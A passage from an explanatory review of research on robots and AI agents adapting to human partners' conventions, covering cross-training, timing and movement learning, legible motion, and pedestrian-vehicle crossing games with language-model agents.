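The losses, not the weights, show when a partner fits none of the models. The weights always add up to 100%, so the best of several poor models can still get most of the weight. But if even the leading model has an average loss of 0.5 on a choice between two actions, it is predicting no better than a coin flip.

A model can be useful even if it only roughly matches the partner. Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in a chase on a 20 × 20 grid, where four agents try to trap a fifth. PLASTIC controlled one of the four, and programs that students had written for a class controlled the others. None of the four hand-written models in PLASTIC's library was correct for these programs. The team averaged 13.36 captures per 500 steps with PLASTIC, and 9.97 when the fourth agent behaved like the student program that PLASTIC had replaced.

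Matching the other players works best in the left-right game, but in the chase it only added another mediocre hunter, and planning around the others' weaknesses worked better. Similarly, a robot whose partner always forgets the washers should bring them.

The researchers also let PLASTIC learn its models by watching 28 other student teams for 50,000 steps each. Adding a model based partly on 100 steps of the new team improved the results. In a related comparison, results with 10 steps of the new team were not significantly worse than with 100. However, these teammates were programs that did not learn during the chase, so they were easier to identify than a person who is also getting used to the robot.

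### Relearning only the partner

If no stored model is close enough, the robot has to learn a new partner's habits, but it shouldn't have to relearn the job. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divide the robot's policy into two parts, much as Lu and colleagues divided driving into an archetype and a culture. A task module learns what the job requires and is the same for everyone. A separate partner module for each person learns what that partnership happens to do. The robot multiplies their probabilities to choose an action:

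π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) = *g*(*a* | *s*) × *hᵢ*(*a* | *z*) / *Z*

Here *g* is the task module and *hᵢ* is the module for partner *i*. The task module also produces *z*, a summary of the situation *s* for the partner module to use. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot and a fitter are hanging a door and have to start at the same hinge, either top or bottom. The robot could also pick up the paint or the glue, but neither would help. The task module gives each hinge a probability of 49%, and the paint and the glue 1% each. With a new fitter, the partner module starts at 25% for each of the four options, so the robot goes to one of the hinges 98% of the time but doesn't favour either. After a few doors with a fitter who starts at the top, the partner module gives the top hinge 70% and each other option 10%. The robot now starts at the top 87% of the time. When the next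 fitter arrives, the robot goes back to trying both hinges equally, but still rarely picks up the paint or the glue.

The task module could still pick up one fitter's habit. To prevent this, Shih and colleagues penalise any difference between the task module's probabilities and the robot's average behaviour across all its training partners. If half the partners start at the top, the penalty pushes the task module towards treating the hinges equally. This works only if the training partners vary. If every fitter in training started at the top, the robot would treat that as part of the job.

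The researchers also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to the next. They recruited 23 pairs, put the partners in separate rooms and had them choose options at the same time. A pair scored only if both partners chose the same good option. After five tries at each of three problems, the pairs moved on to new ones. They coordinated well on the first try when a new problem had the same two good options as an old one, and much less well when the two good options were different.

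In tests on a similar choice game, a block-placing task and a one-colour version of Hanabi, the method generally adapted to new partners better than the alternatives. The partners were programs, some based on the 23 pairs' choices. The researchers also assumed that a partner's choice in one situation reveals nothing about their choices in others. Real fitters are probably more predictable, since someone who starts at the top of every door may well start at the top of a window.

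### Swapping jobs with the robot

A person busy with their own half of the work gives the robot few clues about how they want the other half done. In an early study of this problem, *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) borrowed a solution from human teams, whose members sometimes swap roles in training.

In their task, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills each one. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next. The pair practises in a virtual workshop, alternating between two kinds of round:

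- **Normal roles:** The robot records which screw the person places in each situation and updates its expectations. If the designer treats the initial guess as worth ten past choices, split evenly between two positions, three choices of the left position raise its expected probability from 50% to 62%.
- **Swapped roles:** The person drills and the robot places the screws. The robot adds a fixed reward to each drilling action the person takes, in the situation where they took it.

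The robot then recalculates its policy, using the new rewards and its new expectations of the person.

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT, asked each how they wanted to do the task, and started the robot with a plan that clearly differed from that person's preference. One group swapped roles with the robot. The other group kept its own role and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial robot called Abbie.

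| | Swapped roles | Rated the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |
| Trust in Abbie "to do the right thing at the right time", out of 5 | 3.84 | 2.82 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The times cover only the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie was drilling. The paper reports that role-swapping cut the person's waiting time by 41%, but the averages in the table give a reduction of 29%. (The other group waited 41% longer, which is probably where the figure comes from.)

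The study doesn't show that swapping roles caused the improvement. The people who swapped could demonstrate the right action, while the others could only judge an action after the robot had taken it. A demonstration usually provides more information than a rating. A third group that demonstrated the drilling, without the robot taking over the screws, would have distinguished the effect of swapping roles from the effect of demonstrating.

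### Learning a partner's timing and movements

When a job repeats every few minutes, a robot can learn about its partner as they work. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) describes a system called RAPIDDS that learns in each round how long a person takes to do each task and where they move while doing it, then uses this to plan the next round.

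For timing, RAPIDDS keeps an average and a spread for each task and updates both with Bayes' rule. For movement, it estimates how close the person is likely to come to each point in the workspace. After observing one movement, it gives a point the score

*e*^(−β × distance)

where the distance is from that point to the nearest part of the person's path, and β sets how quickly the score falls. The score is 1 on the path and approaches 0 far away from it.

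RAPIDDS starts from the average for previous people when it works with a new person. Suppose half of them reached across the left-hand paint tray, so a point above the tray starts at 0.5. A new left-handed worker scores 0.9 there every time. If the system gives its starting value the same weight as one observation, the estimate rises to 0.7 after one round, 0.77 after two and 0.8 after three.

The planner looks for the lowest value of

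time to finish + γ × closeness + λ × lack of variety

where γ sets how much the robot should avoid coming close to the person. It has to plan the schedule and the movements together, because each affects the other.

1. It generates candidate schedules, which specify who does each task and in what order.
2. For each schedule, it predicts what the person will be doing during each of the robot's tasks.
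3. It generates movements for the robot with a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a path, and steers them to be quick and to avoid the places where the person is likely to be.
4. A detour may take longer and overlap with a different human task, so it repeats steps 2 and 3 until the overlaps stop changing.
5. It keeps the best schedules and varies them by swapping tasks, changing their order, or adding and removing waits. After several generations, it uses the best one.

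The last term in the formula makes the robot explore. Suppose the robot can paint a part in 20 seconds and estimates that the person would take 25, when they would take 12. A planner that only minimized time might always give the painting to the robot and never correct that estimate. In the simulations, Cuellar and colleagues set λ to 15 for the first half of the rounds, which encouraged the planner to vary who did what, and to zero for the second half.

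The simulations ran 16 rounds with four types of worker, who were fast or slow and took one of two routes. The full system did at least as well as the partial versions with every type. For three of the four types, it found better plans than a version that learned only movements, and for two, it found better plans than a version that learned only timing. Exploration made the system perform worse in the early rounds.

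The researchers then built a painting task with a real robot arm. The person loosens a vice and secures a workpiece in it, while the robot carries paint from a left and a right tray to a mixing bowl. Either can then paint the piece. The robot has to choose its first tray before it sees which hand the person will secure the piece with. The table shows what the robot does with a left-handed person, who gets in its way at the left tray.

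| Setting | Before it knows the person's habits | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 12, either tray first | Picks a tray at random and may get in the way | Uses the left tray early, while the person is at the vice |
| γ = 12, right tray must come first | May get in the way | Takes a longer path around the person |
| γ = 25, either tray first | Makes slower, wider movements | Uses the left tray early |
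| γ = 85, either tray first | Waits until the person has secured the piece | Uses the left tray early, with no need to wait |

In the user study, 32 people aged 18 to 35 did this task. Cuellar and colleagues told half of them to secure the piece with the left hand and half with the right, and trained half to paint quickly and half slowly. After practising until they were consistent, participants did seven rounds with each of four systems, in varying order. One system learned both movements and timing, one only movements, one only timing, and one learned nothing.

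The researchers compared the first round with the average of the last three. Learning movements significantly reduced the penalty for coming too close (p < 0.001), and learning timing significantly reduced the time penalty (p < 0.005). People also ranked the systems that learned their movements higher (p < 0.005) and rated them better at working fluently and staying out of the way. The p-values indicate that the improvements were unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the improvements were.

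This is good evidence that a robot can learn a stable habit within a few rounds. But the participants followed instructions about which hand to use and how fast to paint, so their habits had little chance to change. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that RAPIDDS assumes people behave consistently, and that tiredness or reactions to the robot could change their behaviour. They also noticed that some people minded the robot coming close more than others, although γ was the same for everyone.

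### When the person should change instead

PLASTIC, cross-training and RAPIDDS all adapt the robot's behaviour to its partner. This is a poor choice when the partner's way is worse for both of them and the partner would be willing to change. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot's forward-facing sensor has a better view of the door when the robot faces it, but a person who doesn't know this may turn the table the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

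The model describes each person by a number α, the probability that the person switches to the robot's way at the next step. This probability ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches at once. The robot estimates α from what the person does when the two choose differently.

Suppose the robot considers α values of 0, 0.75 and 1 equally likely, where α is the chance that the person gives way at each step. The robot's way is worth 5 points more than the person's, and each step of disagreement loses 1 point. The person has a 58% chance of giving way at the first step, so insisting gains 2.9 points on average, which is more than the 1 point lost. If the person doesn't give way, the robot can rule out α = 1, and its belief in α = 0 rises to 80%. The chance that the person gives way at the next step falls to 15%. Insisting again would gain 0.75 points on average,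 which is less than the 1 point lost, so the robot should go along with the person. The real system plans further ahead, but it makes the same kind of trade-off.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who worked with a simulated robot through video clips. The robot led some people to a better method, and people were significantly more likely to change their approach with it than with a cross-trained robot. They rated its performance no worse than the cross-trained robot's, and they trusted it more than a robot that always insisted on its own way.

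Two follow-up studies tested whether people's willingness to adapt changes over time and carries over to other tasks. The researchers expected stubborn participants to trust the robot more as it accommodated them, and then to become more willing to adapt, but a study of 43 people who carried the table repeatedly did not support this. In the other study, of 58 people, those who hadn't adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when passing the robot in a hallway. A robot might therefore reuse its estimate of a person's α in another task, but it shouldn't assume the person will become more flexible.

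### When both partners keep changing

A person who works with a robot also learns what to expect from it. If the robot keeps adapting, the behaviour the person is learning keeps changing. Stone and colleagues warned in 2010 that even very simple repeated games become hard to analyse when the teammate adapts too.

The table-carrying model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the two disagree, the person switches with probability α and the robot switches with probability *r*. They agree at the next step only if exactly one of them switches, which has the probability

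α(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − α)

If a person gives way 75% of the time, a robot that holds still has a 75% chance of agreement, and one that always gives way has a 25% chance. If the person gives way only 10% of the time, those chances are 10% and 90%. A robot that always adapts therefore does worst with the most accommodating people, because the two keep swapping places. At least in the model, estimating α, the probability that the person gives way, solves this problem because it lets the robot work out when to hold still.

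Some studies with human participants support the objection. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023) compared working with an adaptive helper to following a plan fixed in advance. Participants found working with the adaptive helper more mentally demanding, partly because they had to anticipate its actions, and they considered the fixed plan more efficient and less frustrating. In the *Overcooked* study by Strouse and colleagues, one participant complained of "chaotic" partners that were impossible to adapt to. Another liked partners that chose a role and kept it, leaving the other role free.

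People also adapt quickly. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people worked with a partly autonomous robotic hand, and their average time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. The researchers varied the order in which people met three versions of the software, so the improvement probably came from the people rather than the software, though some of it may have been practice with the device. If people learn most in the first two or three rounds, RAPIDDS explores at a bad time, because the robot deliberately varies the division of work while its partner is trying to learn it.

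One solution is to change the robot only between rounds. RAPIDDS does this, and Abbie used a fixed policy after practice, so people could rely on each robot's plan while they worked. The robot could also make smaller changes as its partner settles into a routine.

Another approach is to train the robot with partners that adapt. *NestRL* (2026) does this in layers, using only simulated partners. The first agent trained with fixed partners whose conventions it didn't know. It learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after its partner in 85.5% of episodes when both had the same abilities. Two such agents could wait for each other indefinitely. The next agent trained with these waiting partners and learned to commit first. When it didn't know its partner's abilities, it picked up one ingredient and held it to see how the partner reacted. If the ingredient didn't suit the partner, it switched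 recipes in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of those episodes succeeded, so it had learned to test its partner more reliably than to use the result.

A robot also has to notice when a person changes their mind. In the cross-training study, eight of the 36 participants changed their preferred method during practice. Among participants who swapped roles with the robot, it ended up significantly less certain about the next action of those who had changed, so a rise in uncertainty could serve as a warning. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot that watches for a change of goal mid-task, then updates its beliefs and adjusts its help. In *CooT* (2025), an agent playing *Overcooked* took an average of 3.67 episodes to recover after suddenly getting a simulated partner with different preferences. That is quick for a video game, but may be too slow for a fitter if each episode means building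 a whole cabinet.

Adaptation can help even when the robot often misjudges its partner. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found that teams finished sooner when the robot predicted the person's goal and replanned around it. The robot's predictions were wrong 15% to 40% of the time for some tasks, but these errors reduced the benefit only slightly.

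The evidence on both sides comes mostly from short sessions, often with few people. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of research on people and machines that adapt to each other, includes studies with only two or seven participants. A better test would let people work however they liked for several weeks. For half of them, the robot would stop adapting after the first few days. If continued adaptation is the problem, that half should end up working faster and waiting less than the others.

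## Settling who goes first on roads and pavements

Cuellar and colleagues' painting robot had seven rounds to learn one person's habits. A self-driving car that meets a pedestrian at a side street has a few seconds, and the two will probably never meet again. The car can learn in advance how people in that city usually behave, but it has to work out during the encounter what this pedestrian will do.

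A car and a pedestrian act at the same time while watching each other, so every movement is also a signal. If the car slows down to get a better view, the pedestrian may think it is giving way and step out. Their interests also differ slightly, because each does better by going first, although for both, going second is better than colliding.

### Movement as a signal

Roboticists call motion legible if it lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Anca Dragan and colleagues introduced this definition in 2013 and distinguished legible motion from predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with a robot reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight path is the most predictable, but for most of the way it could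 lead to either object. A path that curves outwards early is longer, but it shows sooner which object the robot is reaching for.

The usual score for legibility is

∫ *P*(true goal | movement up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *P* is the observer's belief in the true goal and *f*(*t*) gives more weight to early moments. Suppose an observer's belief at three moments is 50%, 60% and 90% for the straight path and 80%, 90% and 100% for the curved one. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 60% and the curved path 87%.

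Much early work tested legibility on people who stood still and guessed where the robot was going, but someone walking towards a robot in a corridor mainly needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) compared signalling the robot's destination with signalling its passing side in a hallway 2 metres wide. Forty-five people recruited at a university walked back and forth while a robot came the other way. The robot used a different method in each of five trials, and participants then rated it on nine-point scales.

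| What the robot's movement signalled | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Passing side, chosen to avoid the person's predicted side | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Passing side, fixed at random before each encounter | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Nothing (it only avoided collisions) | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 |

People rated the two adaptive methods as significantly more competent than the other three. They also changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side methods than when the robot signalled its destination, which was already clear because the hallway had only two ends. The passing-side signals seem to have helped people move without making them feel better informed, since their ratings of how easily they could tell where the robot wanted to go did not differ significantly between methods.

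A second study, also with 45 people, found that legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention with a number λ. If the robot can pass on the left or the right, the observer's belief that it will pass on the left is

*P*(left) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/λ))

where Δ is how much less wasteful the robot's movement so far would be if it were going left rather than right. With Δ at 0.4, an attentive person (λ = 0.2) is 88% sure and a distracted one (λ = 1) only 60% sure. To make the distracted person 88% sure, the robot would need a Δ of 2, which means a much more obvious swerve. But *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) warns that exaggerated movements can make a robot less predictable, and recommends that it explicitly give way or ask when its movement cannot settle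 the matter.

### Weighing the other person's payoff

A legible car can make clear that it intends to go first, but it still has to decide whether to. Some researchers model that decision with social value orientation, the weight a person gives to another's payoff relative to their own, expressed as an angle. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022), which concerns a vehicle meeting a pedestrian, uses the standard formula:

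total utility = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

At φ = 0° a person cares only about their own payoff, at 90° only about the other person's, and at 45° about both equally. *RACE-SM* (2024) traces the angle to a diagram by Griesinger and colleagues, and notes that Schwarting and colleagues have used the angle to estimate what human drivers intend.

Suppose two drivers reach a narrow gap, where going first is worth 10 and going second 6. A driver at 30° values going first at 11.7 and going second at 10.2, so they go. A driver at 60° has the reverse values, so they wait. A driver at 30° and a driver at 60° therefore get through easily. But two drivers at 30° both go, and two at 60° both wait, so being considerate does not solve the problem if the other driver is equally considerate.

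### A crossing game with 96 players

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied such encounters at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recruited 96 adults, half men and half women, to play a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car on paths that cross. Players cannot steer, but they can speed up or slow down using two keys. Each game lasts about six seconds.

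Each player starts with 50 points and loses about 17 for every second spent changing speed, up to a maximum of 50. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, the car's player scores −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The starting positions and speeds sometimes favour one player. Participants played in groups of three without knowing who their partner was, and a third of each person's games were secretly against a program. The other games produced 3,456 encounters between people.

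Suppose the two start level, and each either immediately speeds up to the maximum or keeps their starting speed. The scores, calculated from the published speeds and distances, would be roughly as follows, with the pedestrian's first.

| | Car speeds up | Car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian speeds up** | −150, −100 | 83, 50 |
| **Pedestrian keeps their speed** | 50, 83 | −150, −100 |

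There are two good equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. The unequal penalties barely favour one over the other. A pedestrian should keep their speed if they think the car is more than 54% likely to speed up, and the car's player should keep theirs if they think the pedestrian is more than 55% likely to speed up. But both players know that the pedestrian has more to lose, so they can use that to break the tie.

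### Three principles and how to measure them

Yang and colleagues sorted the encounters by the two players' combined score. In the best ones, one player sped up and the other kept a steady speed. In the middling ones, both sped up before one gave way. In collisions, neither gave way in time. The researchers identified three principles that distinguished good encounters from bad ones.

The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. A neural network trained on the games estimates the probability that the pedestrian goes first, that the car does, or that they collide. The uncertainty at each moment is the entropy of these three probabilities:

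*h* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy *h* is 1.58 bits. If the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, it is 0.54 bits. The researchers add up the entropy over time and use a total of 5.27 to separate the best encounters from the rest. A game with maximum uncertainty would reach this threshold after 3.3 seconds. A slow game can also reach it, even if the outcome is fairly clear throughout.

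The second principle is that the players' values should complement each other, so that one claims priority and the other yields. The sum of their social value orientations measures this and should be close to 90°. In good encounters the sum quickly settled near 90°, while in collisions it stayed below that.

The researchers don't measure what players value, though. They calculate each angle θ from speeds:

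tan θ = *e*^(other's average speed − own average speed − own current speed + typical speed)

Pedestrian speeds count double here to put them on the same scale as the car's. Multiplying the two players' equations cancels the average speeds, so the angles add up to 90° exactly when the two current speeds average to the typical speed. The table shows this for players whose average speeds so far are equal, with a typical speed of 3.

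| Current speeds | Angles | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 8° and 82° | 90° |
| 3 and 3 | 45° and 45° | 90° |
| 4 and 4 | 20° and 20° | 40° |
| 2 and 2 | 70° and 70° | 140° |

The sum is better understood as a measure of the players' combined speed than of their values. It usefully shows whether both are rushing or both are holding back, but two players who start level and both keep to the typical speed will collide, even though their sum is a perfect 90°.

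The third principle, recognising who has the advantage, deals with that case. The player who started closer or faster usually went first, and when neither had a head start, the car went first more often.

### Five language models take over

The researchers then tested five language models on 6,924 moments from the recorded games. At each one, the model took over from a player for two seconds and set a new target speed every half second, while the other player moved as recorded. The prediction network estimated how likely the model was to collide or to cross first.

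When given only a description of the game, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-4-Maverick were more likely than people to collide, but no more likely to go first. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite was more likely than people to collide and to go first, while GPT-5.4-Mini was less likely to do either. The researchers chose small, fast models, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do.

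Asking the models to first predict the other player's next move made little difference. Telling them to prioritise avoiding collisions over crossing first made them safer but too timid. The best prompt contained the three principles. It told the model to break a deadlock once the total entropy passed 5.27, to speed up if both players were hanging back, and to slow down if both were rushing. It also told a player with a head start to speed up, and told the car to be more assertive and the pedestrian more yielding later in the game. With this prompt, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama had a lower collision risk than people and crossed first about as often.

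This prompt also gave the models the current entropy and angles, which the other prompts left out, so the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the extra information.

### Playing against people

Language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained four small networks, each to copy DeepSeek's decisions under one of four prompts. Twenty-four new participants each played 72 games, 18 with each network, covering both roles and all nine combinations of starting position and speed. The participants believed they were playing each other.

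The paper reports most of the results as percentages, but it also lists participants' individual averages. Together these give the following approximate scores.

| Prompt behind the agent | Agent | Human partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the game only | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Predict the other player first | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Avoid collisions above all | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Three principles | 51 | 68 | 119 |
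| None (two people, from the first experiment) | – | 41.5 each | 83 |

The agent with the three principles scored nearly four times the baseline total and 43% more than pairs of people. Its human partners gained more than it did.

However, the agent that simply avoided collisions already beat human pairs by 28%, and the three principles added only 12% to its total. Collisions dominate these averages because a pair gains about 133 points for a smooth crossing and loses 250 for a collision. One fewer collision in every ten or eleven games would account for the whole gap between human pairs and the best agent. People may also have taken more risks than they would in front of a real car. The researchers paid them by final ranking, which gave them some reason to compete.

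### Does imitation miss the norm?

Yang and colleagues conclude that networks cannot learn the logic of human coordination by imitating recorded behaviour. They trained four more networks on the human games and entered them in a simulated tournament with the four DeepSeek copies. None of these networks did as well as the agent with the three principles. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than the other three, probably because those games included no recoveries from a bad start.

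The tournament doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Human pairs averaged 83 points, so even a perfect imitation of them should lose to an agent that averages 119 with people. A fairer test of whether imitation had captured the norm would check if the copies coordinated as well as the people they copied.

The winning agent learned to coordinate by imitating DeepSeek's decisions, including those in games that were going badly. It had the same design as the networks that copied people, and it received only positions, speeds and similar physical information, without the entropy or the angles. Imitation can evidently teach coordination if the examples are good enough and include difficult situations.

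The researchers also trained two agents by reinforcement learning. One learned from the game's score and related rewards, and its estimated collision risk stayed around 15%. The other had extra rewards based on the principles, and its risk fell to about 5%. But those extras included a reward for both players' welfare and twice the usual penalty for collision risk, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

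Removing the principles one at a time gives a more convincing result. When agents played against copies of themselves, those that ignored advantage did worse, because two identical agents need some difference between them to decide who goes first. Other-play has the same problem in the left-right game, but here the roles and starting positions can provide that difference.

### From the keyboard to the street

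It seems likely that people everywhere benefit when it becomes clear early on who is going first. Who that should be is a local matter. In the game, cars tended to go first when neither side had a head start, but the researchers had given pedestrians the larger penalty, so the result may reflect the scoring more than any custom in Beijing. In a town where drivers normally stop for anyone at the kerb, a car that followed the same advice would go when people expected it to wait. (Whether a car should take advantage of a pedestrian's vulnerability is a separate question.)

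All the players came from one study in one city, and Pelé and colleagues found large differences between pedestrians in Strasbourg and Nagoya. *PopNavShift* (2026), which tests robot navigation with different pedestrian populations, cites a comparison of how people in the United States and Israel avoid collisions. In EPFL's *When self-driving cars become socially intelligent*, Alexandre Alahi, who works on prediction for self-driving vehicles, says companies need a lot of new data for each city, partly because driving customs and pedestrian behaviour differ.

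The game also leaves out much of what people use to settle who goes first on a street. Players can't nod, wave, turn their heads or step sideways. They know both speeds exactly and deal with only one other person. The car never exceeds 6 metres per second (about 13 mph) and can stop within 3 metres. Because participants thought their partner was human, the trial didn't test how they would treat a vehicle they knew to be driverless.

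A good next step would be to run the same game in several countries, with equal penalties for both roles. If cars still went first in one country and pedestrians in another, the difference would probably come from local conventions. The researchers could then test whether an agent tuned in one country coordinated as well in the other.

### When stopping makes things worse

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of film from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one encounter that went wrong. A car slowed as it approached a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street. The parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they began to cross, it moved off, and they jumped back onto the pavement.

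The car avoided a collision at first, but its stop looked like an offer to let the family cross. The researchers found that self-driving cars had particular trouble deciding when to yield and recognising when someone was yielding to them.

At American four-way stops, drivers go roughly in order of arrival. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown explains that a self-driving car may stop, take a long time to decide, then start at the same time as another car and have to stop again. His colleague Hannah Pelikan points out that people have no "time-out mode" when they interact. If they make room for a vehicle, it should go quickly.

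A vehicle's smooth movement can also be ambiguous. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated as a vehicle turned left. Nine of the cases involved self-driving cars. In several of these nine, the car kept a steady speed and the pedestrian slowed down, perhaps because the car never visibly braked to show it would yield.

These studies are good evidence of how misunderstandings develop, but not of how often they happen, because enthusiasts choose which drives to film and upload, and the 2023 study covers software that companies have since replaced. A bad stop can also affect far more people than one confused pedestrian. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which stationary self-driving vehicles blocked traffic, including buses and streetcars in San Francisco, and argues that stopping is not always a safe fallback.

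### Robots that people make room for

Pavements have no lanes or traffic lights, and a slow robot can usually avoid hurting anyone by stopping. Simple robots can therefore get by there, often with people's help. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) describes delivery robots as being "granted passage" by the people around them. The University of Nottingham's *New study finds invisible human work allows robots to deliver* gives examples from the study's recordings. Pedestrians moved aside or slowed down to stay behind a robot, and a window cleaner paused to let one pass, then tapped it with his foot when it slowed.

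For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two cleaning robots for six hours at a large European airport. One robot stopped directly in front of two pairs of travellers, who stopped as well. After a few seconds they began to walk round it, just as it started moving again. It headed into the new path of a mother and child, and the mother had to pull the child along to get past in time.

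At a café, a robot drove towards a small gap between the first and second people in a queue. They stepped apart to let it through, but it stopped, turned its wheel one way and then the other, and went round them. Outside the toilets, a robot steered between waiting travellers and their luggage. In each case the robot was free to use the empty floor, but it didn't recognise that the line of people was a queue or that the bags belonged to someone.

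The airport considered its robots a success, and they mostly avoided collisions and caused only short delays. Brown and colleagues reply that small annoyances add up, especially if robots become common, and that cleaners have to supervise the robots and sometimes take over. The researchers chose their clips to show distinctive problems, so a typical minute would look less chaotic. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, argue that field studies have relied too much on prototypes and controlled experiments, and study robots by walking alongside them in crowded streets.

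People's willingness to help also makes local conventions harder for a robot to learn. A robot that records only collisions and travel times will find that it can get through a queue by driving at it, because people step aside. It might even infer that giving way to robots is a local convention. To correct that mistake, it would have to notice people staring, or compare how they walk when it is there with how they walk when it isn't.

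Surveys may not reveal the problem either, because it is easier to appreciate a robot's caution when you don't have to walk round it. *Look Further* (2026) cites an online study in which people watched video clips of robots passing someone and rated stopping as the most polite behaviour.

### Learning which side to pass on

Head-on encounters are easier to settle if everyone keeps to the same side. *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Everett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to train a robot to do this. In simulation, agents earned a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty for coming too close to each other. To encourage agents to keep right, the researchers added a small penalty whenever an oncoming agent was 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to the right. They defined similar penalty zones for crossing and overtaking, and mirrored all three to teach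 agents to keep left.

The penalty only had to make one of two equally good solutions slightly worse. But agents could get stuck passing on the wrong side, so the researchers sometimes flipped the recorded paths left to right during training. Without this step, some agents were still passing on the wrong side after 2,000 rounds of training.

The table shows how often pairs of agents followed the right-handed rules, which are to pass on the right and overtake on the left.

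| Training | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Right-hand penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Left-hand penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% |

Agents without the penalty developed their own convention, but it was an odd mixture in which they usually both passed and overtook on the right. Following a consistent rule slowed agents only slightly. Their average delay in reaching the goal was 0.27 seconds without the penalty and 0.30 or 0.31 seconds with it.

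Chen and colleagues then ran the right-handed policy on a robot moving at walking speed in a university building. Over ten runs, about ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene. The researchers had chosen the right-handed policy because they were in North America, so the robot did not learn the local habit from these people.

Designers still often make this choice themselves. *Look Further* describes a planner that adds a larger penalty for approaching one side of each person, so the robot tends to pass on the usual side. *SoGuDiff* (2026) describes other systems that estimate such penalties from human demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, or learn the passing side by observing pedestrians. It also describes systems that score possible movements with a vision-language model, whose prompt a designer can reword for a different place.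 *SoGuDiff*'s own system trains on examples of different styles of movement, so an operator can adjust the robot's style after training. Recordings from several cultures, such as those in *ACME* (2026), could help researchers find out which of these habits differ between cultures.

A robot that already had both of Chen and colleagues' policies could choose between them by watching people pass each other. But pavement habits are probably weaker than road rules. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), people said which way they would move to let a slow cart past, and why. The most common reason for moving right was to avoid disturbing people coming the other way, a reason that depends on who else is there.

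Suppose 70% of people in a building keep to the same side, but a robot doesn't yet know which. Once it has seen four more people pass on the right than on the left, it can be about 97% sure that the habit is to keep right. It will still be wrong about three people in ten if it relies on the habit alone. It should use the habit as a first guess and then watch the person, as the adaptive robots in Goyal and colleagues' hallway did. If a visitor drifts towards the robot's side, the robot should move across early and obviously, and then stay there. If it changes sides every time the visitor does, they will keep blocking each other.

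## Which local habits a robot should copy

A robot that learns by watching people can pick up bad habits as well as useful ones. If people in a corridor pass on the right, a robot that does the same makes it easier for everyone to get through. But the same methods would teach a self-driving car to creep through stop signs if local drivers do, because behavioural cloning only scores how closely the car reproduces recorded driving. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the trade-offs behind the driving, but from drivers who care little about pedestrians, it would learn to give pedestrians little weight.

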